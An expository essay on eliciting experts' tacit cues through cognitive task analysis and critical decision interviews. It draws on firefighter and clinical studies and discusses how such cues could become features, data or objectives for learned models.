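# Eliciting the tacit cues that human experts use and learned models lack

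## What a tacit cue is and how a learned model can lack it

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot readily put into words. It is common in skilled work. A nurse on a neonatal ward looks at a newborn and calls a doctor while the monitors still show normal readings. A fire officer orders a crew out of a building and has trouble saying afterwards what prompted the order. Usually the expert has responded to a cue, a sign that changes how they read the situation, such as the colour of smoke or the look of an infant. Psychologists have developed a family of interview and observation methods, called cognitive task analysis, to describe the thinking that a skilled task requires, and have used the results in training courses and decision aids.

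The same methods might also help with learned models. A learned model gets its behaviour from fitting data rather than from rules written by hand. For example, a hospital might take the vital signs and blood results of many thousands of past patients, along with a record of who deteriorated, and adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions match that record as closely as possible. The model's objective is the score that this fitting is meant to improve. A feature is any quantity that the model takes as input, or represents internally, and can use in a prediction or choice. Its world model is what it has learned to represent about how its surroundings work. An expert's cue may have no counterpart in any of these. Whether an interview could supply one depends on what kind of knowledge the cue is and where in the model the gap lies.

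### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example is a cyclist who keeps upright without being able to say how. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) notes that the cyclist may even have an entirely wrong theory of balance and still be able to ride.

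Polanyi explains tacit knowledge by distinguishing focal awareness, which is of what we attend to, from subsidiary awareness, which is of what we rely on. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on the feel of the bat. If he looks at the bat instead, the stroke fails. Similarly, a doctor attends to the disease and relies on many small signs in the patient, many of which the doctor never considers individually. Polanyi holds that we can say what we are attending to but are unsure or ignorant of what we are relying on. People can make some of these particulars explicit by turning their attention to them, as motion studies of skilled workers do. But a sign looks different once it is isolated than it did when it served as a clue. This is a concern for anyone planning to interview experts about their cues, because interviews require experts to shift their attention in this way.

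Polanyi also drew on a laboratory experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McLeary, in which people saw nonsense syllables flashed briefly and received an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon came to anticipate the shock when a shock syllable appeared, but when asked which syllables these were, they named the wrong ones. The task is very different from work on a hospital ward, but the experimenters had chosen the cue themselves, so they could check what people said against what had set off the reaction. Nobody can make that check when a nurse assesses an infant, because nobody knows beforehand which cue the nurse is responding to.

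Knowledge can go unsaid for different reasons. The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent decades studying how scientists pass on their skills, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone took the trouble. It stays unsaid either because someone is keeping it secret or because it does not occur to the expert that the listener needs to hear it, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences" in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. He came to think that much of what the builders of an early type of laser had to learn from one another in person was of this kind.

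Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living in that community. Riding a bicycle through traffic requires collective knowledge, because the rider has to know what other road users will expect and tolerate. Collins also uses the example of a master baker: a machine can do much of the baker's work, but the society that eats the bread decides how much a loaf can vary and still be acceptable.

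Collins holds that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that collective knowledge cannot, as far as anyone can now foresee. A cyclist's ability to balance is somatic knowledge that physics can describe, but asking the cyclist will not produce the description. Interviews are therefore most likely to work for relational knowledge, while bodily skill requires measurement. The kinds mostly occur together and feel alike to the person who has them, so an interviewer cannot sort them in advance.

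*Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) disputes the definition and name of the relational kind, and argues that anyone who calls knowledge tacit should say for whom and when. The paper also raises the case of tacit knowledge that is individual and intellectual, which seems to have no place in Collins's scheme. A nurse's reading of an infant looks a good deal like this. Polanyi had treated diagnosis as an intellectual skill, structured like a bodily skill but with finely graded signs instead of muscular movements. Such knowledge may well be open to interview, at least in part, so Collins's three kinds do not settle whether an expert's cues can be elicited.

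### Three ways a model can lack a cue

The clearest case of a model lacking a cue is when nobody recorded it. The chart had no field for the infant's colour, so nothing in the training data corresponds to it. Polanyi describes a similar case, in which Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice, Gold. Fuchs recognised him only after seeing a film of him walking, which showed the movement missing from the photographs.

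Omissions of this kind are probably common. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, observe that experts facing rare and difficult problems use critical cues that typical task descriptions leave out. A hospital that designs its records from such descriptions will leave out the same cues. It can fix this by starting to record them, with a camera, a sensor or a box on the chart where the nurse enters a rating. Further training on the old data helps only to the extent that the recorded inputs correlate with the missing one. If infants who turn grey also tend to have falling oxygen levels, for example, a model that takes in oxygen levels already has some of the information that colour would provide.

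Sometimes the data contain the cue, but training gave the model little reason to use it. Suppose the ward films every cot and feeds the video to the model, so that the infant's colour is recorded among millions of pixel values. If a change of colour was the early sign in only a handful of the training cases, ignoring it barely increases the training error, and the model may well not learn to use it. The same can happen if the hospital trained the model to predict length of stay when the nurse's concern is infection. The engineers need more cases in which colour separates sick infants from well ones, a prediction target closer to what the nurse is watching for, or a hand-built feature that isolates skin colour from the rest of the picture. A better camera would not help. In an interview, the nurse could help simply by telling the engineers where in the picture to look.

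A model may also represent the cue accurately while its objective gives the cue no weight. For example, a system that assigns hospital beds might have an objective that counts only the number of patients who pass through the ward in a week. Its world model may track patients' distress, since distressed patients take longer to discharge. The system can predict distress accurately and still move a frightened patient at three in the morning because the move frees a bed. It has the information but lacks a value, which is something a decision-maker treats as worth protecting or pursuing, as distinct from a fact used to predict. Better sensors and more data would improve its predictions of distress without changing its decision. Somebody has to change the objective, perhaps with a penalty for night moves or a rule that forbids them, and decide how much a night's sleep counts against a free bed.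 Nurses may have views on that, but their answer can't be checked against a record of outcomes.

These failures look identical from the outside because in each case the nurse reacts to something and the model does not. To narrow down the cause, engineers can first check whether the records contain the cue. If they do, engineers can train a second, small model to recover the cue from the main model's internal state. If the small model fails, that suggests the main model's training discarded the cue. If it succeeds, the main model contains the information but may not use it, and engineers can check the training objective next.

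### Whether the cue adds anything

An expert may rely on a cue, and the cue may be a good one, and it may still be useless to a particular model because the model's inputs already carry the same news. What counts is added information: what the cue tells about an outcome beyond what the existing inputs already tell. Write Y for the outcome, X for the inputs the model has and Z for the cue. The cue matters for Y, given X, if

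P(Y | X, Z) ≠ P(Y | X)

for at least some cases. The expression on the right is the probability of the outcome given the inputs, and the one on the left is the same probability once the cue is known as well. If the two differ, then among cases that are alike in everything the model takes in, the cue still separates those more likely to end badly from those less likely.

Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 10% risk of falling seriously ill. A nurse who doesn't know the scores worries about 20 of them. Eight of those 20 fall ill, as do 2 of the other 80. The model is right about the group as a whole, but its score doesn't reflect a sixteenfold difference in risk between the patients who worried the nurse (40%) and the rest (2.5%). If the ward has staff to watch 20 patients closely, choosing them at random from this group would catch 2 of the 10 cases on average, while following the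 nurse would catch 8. The nurse is wrong about 12 of the 20 and misses 2 patients who fall ill, but an expert can add information without being reliable or better than the model overall.

A nurse's worry can look informative even when it adds nothing to the model's prediction. In a slightly different ward, the model correctly gives 100 patients a 10% risk of falling ill and another 100 a 30% risk. The nurse worries about 10 patients in the low-risk group, of whom 1 falls ill, and 60 in the high-risk group, of whom 18 do. Across the ward, 19 of the 70 patients who worried the nurse fell ill (27%), compared with 21 of the other 130 (16%). But within each group, the risk is the same whether or not the nurse was worried, at 10% in the low-risk group and 30% in the high-risk group. The nurse's worry is only a rough reflection of the risk the model had already estimated.

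The first example shows that the nurse's worry adds information to the model's score, but not whether the cue is missing from the model's inputs. Two patients can both score 10% with different inputs, such as an old man with a slight fever and a young woman with low blood pressure. The nurse may be responding to something in those inputs, in which case training neglected the cue and a model fitted better to the same data could learn it. If the worry still adds information among patients whose inputs all match, the records do not contain the cue.

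There are two further complications. A worried nurse does something about it, and if the doctor who comes prevents the illness, the patients who caused the worry will fall ill less often than they otherwise would have, so the figures understate what the nurse knew. And the test is always relative to a chosen Y. A patient's distress might add nothing to a forecast of bed turnover and still be a reason to leave that patient alone. Nor does a positive result say what the nurse noticed. Worry is a verdict, and the sign behind it still has to be found, which is the job of the interview. (How large such differences are in practice, and how far chance could produce them, is a matter for statistical tests on real records.)

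### The knowledge bottleneck

Computer scientists tried to get experts' knowledge into machines by asking for it long before today's learned models. In the 1980s, the leading commercial hope of artificial intelligence was the expert system, a program that solves problems by applying a large stock of knowledge about one specialist field. A knowledge engineer would ask a specialist how they reached conclusions and write the answers down as rules of the form "if these findings are present, conclude this". Enthusiasm far exceeded results, and at the height of the boom Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) warned in *Expert Systems* of "unrealistic expectations".

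Extracting the rules from experts was the slow part, and people in the field called it a bottleneck. Garvan ES-1, a system for interpreting thyroid tests that went into routine use in 1984, grew to about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses and became hard to maintain. Its developers added about two rules a day. After they rebuilt it, they could add about ten an hour, so part of the difficulty came from how they had organised the knowledge, not from the experts.

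Part of the problem did lie with the experts, or with how engineers questioned them. Klein and MacGregor argue that much of an expert's knowledge has become routine, and so automatic and unconscious, which makes it hard to reach by going through the task step by step. They add that the engineers' formats could distort the answers, since a diagnostician who does not think in fault trees (branching diagrams of what can go wrong) may misrepresent the work when an interviewer insists on one. Collins (2024) gives a more radical diagnosis in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*. He argues that rules taken from experts describe a community's practice from the outside, and that a program following them cannot tell when members of the community would legitimately break them. If he is right, better interviewing would have helped only up to a point.

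Learning from examples seemed to avoid the whole problem. The computer scientists Michalski and Chilausky claimed that rules a machine derived from examples could outperform rules from interviews in practical trials. Bloomfield set out to examine this claim in a paper on whether machine induction could relieve the bottleneck. Neural networks went further and dispensed with written rules. Such a network makes a guess, receives a signal about how good the guess was, and adjusts the strengths of its internal connections to make better guesses more likely. It can learn chess without a grandmaster explaining anything. Collins notes that such a machine can learn to beat anyone at chess in a day or two by playing millions of games against itself.

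Chess suits the method in one respect, because the position on the board is the whole situation and the machine has all of it. Few workplaces are like that. Language models have a far broader record to learn from, but it is mostly written. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that the knowledge experts use at the edge of a science circulates largely in speech, inside small closed groups. Their main case is a survey in which Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. A physics professor had written it competently, but the physicists chose not to pursue it. Among their reasons were that they had never heard of the journal or the author, that something about the style was off, and that the journal and the paper cited the same small circle of people.

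The same article tested language models older than today's, so the results are little evidence of what current ones can do. The survey does not depend on those tests, but a small group of physicists in one specialty is weak evidence for a claim about expertise in general. A model could also check several of the physicists' reasons against written records, for example by looking up an author's publications or counting how often a journal cites itself. Collins and Thorne grant that one could build an index of self-citation, but reply that it would be hard to know where to set the limit.

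## How a critical decision interview is carried out

The critical decision method is an interview in which an expert recounts, several times and in more detail each time, one difficult incident from their past. The interviewer wants to learn what the expert noticed, what they took it to mean and what they did about it. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the method in the 1980s in studies of fire officers, and soon used it with paramedics, tank platoon leaders and design engineers.

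They adapted it from an older procedure for analysing jobs. *The critical incident technique* (Flanagan, 1954) set out a way of collecting accounts of particular incidents, which had grown out of the selection of American aircrews in the Second World War. An analyst using Flanagan's technique describes what people did in an incident and what helped or hindered them. The critical decision method uses the incident to study the thinking behind the behaviour, as Brown, Power and Gore (2024) explain in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, a guide for management researchers.

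### Recognising a situation as typical

The interviewer's questions are based on a theory of how experienced people decide under pressure. In textbook decision analysis, people list every option, estimate the probability and value of each outcome, and choose the option with the highest expected value. Klein and MacGregor observe that experts in the field rarely report considering more than one option. They propose instead the recognition-primed decision model, a psychological model of how people decide. In this model, experts recognise a situation as typical of a kind they know, and therefore know which goals they can achieve, which cues to watch, what to expect next and how to respond in the usual way.

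The process takes three forms. In the automatic form, the expert recognises the situation and acts. For example, a fire officer realises that a simple fire in a laundry chute has spread through the top floor of an apartment building, and calls a second alarm. In the verified form, the expert has time to check the usual response before ordering it, often by imagining it carried out. In the serial form, the expert rejects or modifies the usual response and moves on to the next most typical one. One commander, who had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass, considered three options one at a time, without comparing them. He saw that the standard harness would not work, rejected another standard piece of equipment, then imagined the rescue with a ladder belt and went ahead.

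If the theory is right, asking an officer why he preferred one option to another will often reveal little, because he didn't compare options. The interviewer has to ask what made the situation look like a familiar kind, but the officer may not know that either. Klein and MacGregor found that critical cues were particularly hard to obtain for decisions made by recognition, and easier when the expert had had time to deliberate. The method therefore has the most trouble with the most tacit cues, which are also the most likely to be missing from written records.

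Klein and MacGregor recommend choosing an unusual incident that ended well only because someone experienced was in charge. They argue that this is "where expertise is stretched far enough to become visible". Experts have little to say about routine work, and in a wholly novel situation they are novices too and show only a general ability to reason.

Because the interview focuses on difficult incidents, it does not show how often a cue also appears when nothing goes wrong. A learned model needs those ordinary cases to learn how much weight to give the cue. The interview can suggest what to record, but the ordinary cases have to come from another source.

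### The order of the interview

In the study of urban fire officers, interviews took about two hours. The interviewer asked for the most recent incident that had been a challenge to command. Klein and MacGregor prefer incidents from the previous three months, although they found that memory for such events seemed quite good even after a year or more. They look for serious incidents, because these depend less on standard procedure, and for incidents in which the expert made mistakes. Brown and colleagues add that the interviewee must have personally made decisions that affected the outcome.

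The officer then tells the whole story from the alarm onwards, and the interviewer interrupts as little as possible. This establishes the interviewer as a listener rather than an interrogator. It also lets the officer say what mattered before the interviewer's questions suggest an answer.

Next, the interviewer and the expert build a timeline. In the version Brown and colleagues describe, the interviewer retells the story from notes and invites the expert to correct it. Power and Alison, who interviewed emergency commanders this way, asked them to imagine a film of the incident and pick out the scenes it would need. Fire officers often drew a map as well. The order of events matters more than clock times, though interviewers can sometimes check both against the fire department's report.

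The early fire studies also coded the source of each piece of information, such as the officer's own senses, a dispatcher, another firefighter or a member of the public. Interviewers marked facts that were unknown at the time and noted when they came to light. An engineer would need the same marks, because a model trained on facts that emerged only afterwards will look accurate in testing and then fail in use, when those facts are not yet available.

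Once the timeline is in place, the interviewer goes back through it looking for shifts in how the expert understood the situation. At each shift, the interviewer asks what new information arrived and how it changed the expert's goals. Sometimes a goal becomes more specific, as when "put out the fire" becomes "stop it reaching the roof", and sometimes the expert replaces it, as when an officer stops fighting the fire and starts getting residents out.

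The interviewer also asks about decision points, which are moments when someone could have acted differently. A moment counts even if the expert didn't think of the alternative at the time, since a less experienced person might have chosen it. The questions cover the objective, the information available and the officer's confidence in it, the other options, and the rule or earlier case behind the choice. Officers also rated the time pressure from 1 to 4 and said how conscious they had been of making a decision.

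Finally, the interviewer asks hypothetical questions, such as what would have happened if nobody had ordered the evacuation, or what a less experienced officer would have done. Klein and MacGregor included such questions among their other probes, while Brown and colleagues ask them in a separate final pass. When Power and colleagues asked hospital consultants how a novice might have handled a difficult referral to intensive care, the consultants often recalled mistakes they had seen junior doctors make. Experts may well find it easier to describe someone else's mistake than their own skill, so asking about novices can reveal a cue that a direct question missed.

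### What each probe is meant to draw out

A probe is a prepared question that asks for one kind of knowledge. Klein and MacGregor list eight types, with examples from their studies of firefighters, tank crews and military command staff.

| Probe | What it draws out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Other readings and actions possible at a decision point | Whether to use a harness, a strap or a ladder belt for a rescue |
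| Cues | Mainly sensory information that affected the expert's understanding | The colour of smoke as a sign of the fire's heat |
| Causal factors | What drives events and limits what can be done | Roof construction, which determines whether crews can go onto the roof |
| Goal shifts | Radical changes in the reading of the situation | A fire is too advanced to put out, so the crew must evacuate the building |
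| Analogues | Earlier incidents that suggested a cause, a goal or an option | A commander remembered a burning billboard crashing into the street and moved a crowd back |
| Errors | Poor readings or choices that the expert admits | A cadet tank officer chose a poor overview position because he misjudged what others could see |
| Hypotheticals | The expectations and reasons behind an action | What might have happened if the crew had not acted |
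| Desired data | Information the expert wanted and did not have | More specific data on where enemy and friendly forces were |

Interviewers choose among these probes to suit the job. The researchers needed probes about perception to find out how paramedics recognised heart attacks. In a study of staff who ran information systems, they asked about concepts and typical cases but not perception.

The cue probe is the obvious way to find a missing feature, but a cue on its own can mislead. Smoke of the same colour may mean different things depending on what is burning, so an engineer also needs the answers about causal factors to know which other inputs to combine with the cue. Questions about desired data identify information that even the expert lacked, which a sensor may be able to supply.

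### What the analyst makes of the answers

The simplest product is a critical cue inventory, a list of the information and perceptual cues that experts used to assess a situation. For urban fires, a checklist drawn from the inventory included the colour, amount and toxicity of smoke, the age and materials of the building, and the direction of the wind. Klein and MacGregor consider the paramedic inventory their strongest. It listed cues for recognising heart attack victims, including cues that appeared before the standard symptoms, and became the basis for a training video.

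A cue on the analysts' list may still not be defined well enough to measure. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) describes a project on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, at a children's hospital in Cincinnati. The team interviewed 14 physicians, from interns to senior faculty, and obtained 23 incident accounts. At least two analysts separately extracted the cues from each account and then agreed on a list. One important cue was capillary refill, which is how quickly colour returns to the skin after someone presses on it. The physicians assessed it in different ways, so the analysts had to draw up an inventory for this one cue. If a hospital added a "capillary refill" box to its charts without specifying how to assess it, the hospital would collect several different measurements under one name.

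A situation assessment record lists events in order. It starts with the expert's first reading of the situation, including its cues and goals, and the decisions made under it. Each later reading is either an elaboration, in which the goals become more explicit, or a shift, in which new goals replace the old ones. An engineer can use the record to see which cues were available before each decision.

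Decision point analysis classifies the expert's decisions. For each one, the analyst judges whether the expert considered options one at a time or together, whether the chosen action was standard or newly invented, whether the expert used mental imagery, and how long the decision took. Klein and MacGregor describe this work as largely inferential and useful mainly for basic research. It is also the least useful product for finding features, because most of it concerns how the expert decided rather than what the expert saw.

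The stories can be useful without any coding. Klein and MacGregor gave brief case studies of how data analysts worked to a sponsor who was thinking of building an expert system. After reading them, the sponsor dropped the project.

### Think-aloud and a shorter interview

In a think-aloud study, a person says what they are thinking while doing a task, and the researcher analyses the transcript. The researcher can give everyone the same problem and does not have to rely on memories of an old event. Klein and MacGregor accept that their method gives up this control in order to study real emergencies, which can't be scheduled and which an officer is unlikely to agree to narrate as they happen. Experts also have little to say aloud when a task is familiar, and they show little of their expertise when it is unfamiliar.

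Some of their objections apply to their own method too. They warn that people may distort their thinking when they put wordless events into words, and that asking "why" encourages them to give reasons that had no part in it. But a critical decision interviewer also asks how the officer selected an option and what rule he was following. (How much experts leave out, and whether they can report what moved them, are questions for experiments.)

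A critical decision interview takes practice to conduct, and the US Navy wanted a method its course designers could use without long training. *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) presents a shorter set of interviews designed for them. Militello, who led the work, later explained that the team started with the steps new interviewers found hardest and designed each part to make one of them easier.

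The task diagram helps an interviewer who is new to the field. The expert divides the task into three to six steps and says which of them require difficult thinking. This usually takes 20 minutes or less.

In a knowledge audit, the interviewer asks for short examples of different aspects of expertise, such as noticing what others miss, knowing how a situation arose and where it is heading, improvising, or distrusting equipment. This avoids the need to find one rich incident. For each example, the interviewer asks about the cues and strategies involved and why a novice would struggle. A fire officer, asked about noticing during search and rescue, said that searchers stop and hold their breath to listen for a victim's breathing. Novices have trouble with this because their breathing apparatus and the fire are noisy, and because they don't know what sounds to listen for.

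In the simulation interview, the expert works through a ready-made scenario, which can be as simple as a paper exercise, and then answers questions about its main events. The expert doesn't need to reconstruct a timeline from memory. The analyst can combine the answers from all the interviews in a cognitive demands table, which lists the difficult parts of the task, why they are difficult, common errors, and the cues and strategies experts use.

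Militello and colleagues acknowledge that examples from the knowledge audit often lack the detail of a critical decision account and its sense of how events unfolded. In the simulation interview, experts can respond only to signs the scenario contains. The sepsis team in Cincinnati met this problem when it built training scenarios from its interviews. Physicians relied on some cues that hospital simulations usually left out because they were hard to reproduce, so the team wrapped a mannequin's hands and feet in ice to imitate cold extremities.

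The choice of interview depends on why the model lacks the cue. If nobody recorded the cue, a scenario written from the records will lack it too, so the interviewer should ask about real incidents. If the cue is in the data but the model does not use it, a simulation may work better. The interviewer can show several experts exactly the inputs the model received and ask each what stands out.

### From a burning tanker to a candidate feature

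Occasionally an expert describes a cue that could almost serve as a model feature as it stands. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting how many floors of the buildings she could see. If she could not see the tenth floor by ten in the morning, she expected that pilots would be unable to take off until after lunch. Because her rule specifies a measurement, a time and a prediction, an engineer could test it by pointing a camera at the same buildings and comparing the count with the airport's departure log. Hoffman remarks that such a rule would hardly be allowed into a formal operating procedure, so an engineer would not have found it by reading the manuals.

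Most cues take more work to elicit. Klein and MacGregor print the full account of one incident, in which a tanker truck loaded with jet fuel overturned and caught fire on a motorway ramp during the morning rush hour. The chief who took command had never dealt with a tanker fire, and another tanker stood about fifty feet behind the burning one. He saw that the truck had ruptured lengthwise instead of splitting in half, and he "breathed a sigh of relief, because the danger of explosion was less". Crews set up water streams to protect the firefighters while they waited about 15 minutes for a supply from the nearest hydrant. The fire was intense but burning straight up.

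The table shows the steps an analyst and an engineer might take to turn the remark about the flames into a feature. Klein and MacGregor do not turn such cues into features, and the feature, sensor, time scale and prediction in the table are hypothetical.

| Step | Result | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | The fire was "burning straight up and not threatening to expand much" | The interviewers' summary of what the chief told them |
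| Timeline entry | The chief sees the flames after the first engines arrive and before the foam units do | The order of the account, which gives no clock time |
| Cue | The flames rise vertically | The chief's observation, as summarised |
| Meaning of the cue | Vertical flames are a sign that the fire will not spread soon | The analyst's inference |
| Candidate feature | The angle at which the flames lean towards the other tanker | The analyst's inference |
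| Sensor | A thermal camera on the first engine to arrive | The engineer's choice |
| Time scale | The average angle over 30 seconds, used to forecast the next 15 minutes | The engineer's choice, based on the wait for hydrant water |
| Testable prediction | Among fires with similar fuel, slope and recorded wind, those that lean less towards nearby objects are less likely to reach them | A hypothesis to check against other fires |

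Only the early part of the table comes from the expert. Even the link between the vertical flames and the low risk of spreading is uncertain, because the account joins the two with "and". The chief may have judged that the fire would not spread for some other reason, such as the slope of the ramp. He used "because" when he talked about the rupture, so that link is clear. An interviewer who noticed the gap could ask how he knew the fire would not expand, or what he would have done if the flames had been leaning towards the other tanker. His answers might also suggest how far the flames can lean before they are dangerous.

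The chief told this story 18 months after the fire, so he may have misremembered what he saw and when. Brown and colleagues reply to such worries that the method is not meant to recover exactly what happened. That may be good enough for a study of how managers think, but an engineer needs to know whether a cue was visible before the outcome. The prediction in the table, however, doesn't depend on the chief's memory. The angle of the flames is a useful feature if it helps to forecast other fires, even if he never relied on it, but it adds nothing if it only reflects the wind and the model already has good wind measurements.

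Later in the incident, once the foam units were at work, the chief felt the situation was pretty much under control. Then a storm sewer behind him exploded because burning fuel had run into the drains. He called another alarm and put a second chief in charge of the sewers while he stayed with the tanker. An analyst filling in a situation assessment record would also have trouble classifying this change, because the first chief gained a new goal without giving up the old one.

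The explosion also makes the result of testing the feature depend on which outcome an engineer chooses. The vertical flames were a good sign if the outcome is whether flames reach the other tanker, but a misleading one if it is any new fire within the hour. An interviewer could then use the probe for desired data and ask the chief what he would have wanted to know before the sewer exploded. If he said where the fuel was going, an engineer might combine a map of the drains with thermal images of the road. An inventory of the cues the chief used would not have contained that feature, because it relies on information he lacked.

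## Interview studies of firefighters and pilots

The tanker fire was one of 32 incidents that Gary Klein's team collected in 1985, in the study that led to the recognition-primed decision model. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) reported the results for the US Army in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*. Later researchers used the same kind of interview with firefighters in Britain and Nigeria and with helicopter pilots. They drew their lists of cues from people's descriptions of events that nobody had recorded in enough detail to check. Researchers who study airline pilots in simulators can instead choose the cue themselves and film where the pilot looks.

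### The 1985 fireground study

The team approached ten fire departments, and seven took part. It interviewed 26 officers (16 chiefs, 4 captains and 6 lieutenants), who had served for 23.2 years on average and at least 12 years each. The officers described 32 incidents, of which 29 were fires, two were rescues and one was a gas leak. These came from slightly fewer separate events, because the team divided one enormous fire at an oil pumping station into three incidents and counted another fire twice when two officers of different rank described it. Nineteen of the 32 incidents had happened within the past year.

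The researchers picked out 156 decision points and judged how the officer had made each decision. They separated the pumping station incident from the others because it was so different.

| How the officer decided | Pumping station | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the situation to a familiar type | 10 | 114 |
| Matched it to one particular earlier case | 0 | 3 |
| Constructed a new option | 4 | 7 |
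| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 22 | 134 |

Klein and colleagues combine the first two rows and report that officers handled 127 of the 156 decisions, or 81%, by matching. Matching was most common in the most urgent cases, when lives were under threat. Officers used it for 37 of those 39 decisions and compared options in none.

These figures depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. The researchers could count a moment as a decision point even if the officer had seen no other option, so the interviewers sometimes had to suggest an alternative. An officer who did the obvious thing could therefore add to the total for recognition, and a team that picked out more such moments would probably have reported a higher percentage.

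The team also didn't formally measure whether different coders would classify the decisions the same way. Coding took three to seven hours per incident, and the researchers considered a formal check impractical. Instead, a colleague criticised each analysis and the two principal investigators reread it. Some categories were hard to tell apart. For example, the researchers had planned to count decisions that followed a procedural rule, but could not reliably distinguish these from matches to a familiar type. The report classifies 18 decisions as comparisons in one place, but says elsewhere that officers compared options in only 16.

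Recognition would still hold a majority unless the coders had misclassified about 50 of the 127 matches. The result also contradicted the researchers' prediction that officers under pressure would compare just two options, which they had thought was a radical hypothesis. They first asked about rules and deliberate comparisons, and turned to other explanations only when the officers couldn't supply any. The finding that these officers seldom reported comparing options is probably sound, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

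The study included no novices. The nearest thing to a comparison group is the crews at the pumping station fire, experienced firefighters who had never seen a fire like it. A tank had ruptured in midwinter, and the burning oil made a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. Crews from six small towns spent two days trying to decide what to do, then took the third off to plan. One commander recalled that "our heads were like stone". They contained the fire after a week, largely because they brought in consultants who knew such fires and immediately saw what was needed. Officers compared options or constructed new ones at 12 of the 22 decision points in this fire, compared with 17 of 134 elsewhere in the study. Their inexperience with such fires may explain the difference, but so may the fact that they had hours to think and usually decided in groups.

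The researchers studied how the officers made decisions but didn't score the results, so none of this shows that the officers decided well. One commander sent for a ladder belt to rescue a woman from an overpass. Ladder belts are made to fit firefighters in heavy coats, and she slipped through hers and fell. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists, but he hadn't thought of it because firefighters no longer saw rope as a main rescue tool. Klein and colleagues also observe that commanders tend to keep fighting a fire after they should have given up the building. A model trained to imitate these officers would learn such habits along with their skill.

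### Signs in smoke, steam and roofs

Klein and colleagues put little weight on the exact headings of the cue checklist they drew up from these interviews. The incident accounts are more useful to an engineer because some of them include the change the officer was watching for and how long it should have taken.

At a fire in a plastics factory, the commander aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke. If the water had been reaching the heart of the fire, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. A much larger wing did in fact lie behind the part of the factory he could see. A model could not learn this cue from a photograph of the smoke, because the cue depends on when the water was turned on and how the colour changes over the next minute.

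An officer at an apartment fire noticed the same sign, but it had a different cause. He had sent crews into the building and became worried when several minutes passed without white smoke. Steel safety doors had stopped the crews from getting to the third floor, and they had gone to fetch tools without telling him. In both fires, the missing white smoke meant that water wasn't reaching the flames. Both officers learned the reason from other information, the one at the factory from his crew on the roof and the one at the apartment building from the radio.

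The factory roof shows how an expert can name a cue without conveying how to recognise it. Firefighters reported that the roof felt spongy. The commander went up to check, because all roofs can feel spongy to inexperienced people, and then ordered everyone off. According to Klein and colleagues, nobody can describe what a spongy roof feels like, and firefighters learn it by walking on sound roofs and weak ones. An engineer can still learn from an interview that how much a roof gives matters. The engineer could then measure how far roofs bend under a known weight, but would need examples of roofs that held and roofs that failed to decide how much bending is dangerous.

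### The floor that collapsed

One incident in the 1985 study seems to show an expert acting on a cue he couldn't name. A firefighter led his crew into a burning house, found what looked like the source of the fire at the back and sprayed it with water. The water had less effect than he expected. He noticed the house was getting very hot and very quiet, had no idea what was going on, and suddenly ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire had been in the basement beneath them.

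The officer attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues infer that his cue was a mismatch, in that the heat, noise and effect of water did not fit the pattern he knew from other house fires.

The incident account in the report's appendix is fuller than the main text and makes the officer look much less mystified. He was a captain in charge of the first floor, and he usually left the ear flaps of his mask open so he could feel the heat. He told the interviewers that the fire "didn't react normally", because something that is cooled should become cool and this fire had not. "The quietness got me," he added. "There was something wrong."

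The captain himself named the heat, the quiet and the water's lack of effect, and he described the mismatch between the water and the heat. He couldn't explain that mismatch until he learned about the basement. The investigators combined his observations into a single cue and proposed that this cue, rather than some other sign or a general unease, made him give the order. The interview did elicit the signs, but it didn't establish that they caused his decision.

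Even the list of signs may be unreliable. The fire happened ten years before the interview, making it one of the four oldest incidents in the study. By then the captain had long known that the fire was in the basement, so he may have remembered the heat and the quiet more clearly than he felt them, or honestly given a reason that he worked out later. The two accounts also differ about how the incident ended. In the main text, the floor fell within a minute of the crew's evacuation. In the appendix, the captain was still inside because he had stayed to ask about a man the others thought was missing, and he escaped by jumping through a window as the floor of the next room gave way.

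Researchers who use the method generally trust such memories. In *The role of expertise in dynamic risk assessment*, Okoli, Watt and colleagues (2016) interviewed 16 fire officers about 65 decision points and concluded that experienced officers don't easily forget incidents that tested their skill, even after ten years. That may well be true of the incident as a whole, but a vivid story doesn't establish a detail as fine as whether the captain noticed the quiet before he gave the order or only thought of it later.

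The captain's account gives model builders a useful hypothesis. When water on the visible flames fails to cool a room, the fire may be somewhere else, possibly below. The only measurements needed to test this are the room's temperature and the times the hoses were on, but the data would have to include fires in which a room stayed hot and the floor held. Interviews about difficult incidents are unlikely to supply those cases.

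### Forty-one cues from Britain and Nigeria

In *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*, Okoli and two co-authors later tried to list more systematically what fire officers notice. They interviewed 15 experienced officers in the UK and 15 in Nigeria, for between one and two and a half hours each. Some had served for only eight years. The researchers found participants partly by asking officers to recommend others, and obtained 134 decision points from the interviews. Two of the researchers reviewed samples of the coding, and all three then agreed on a final scheme.

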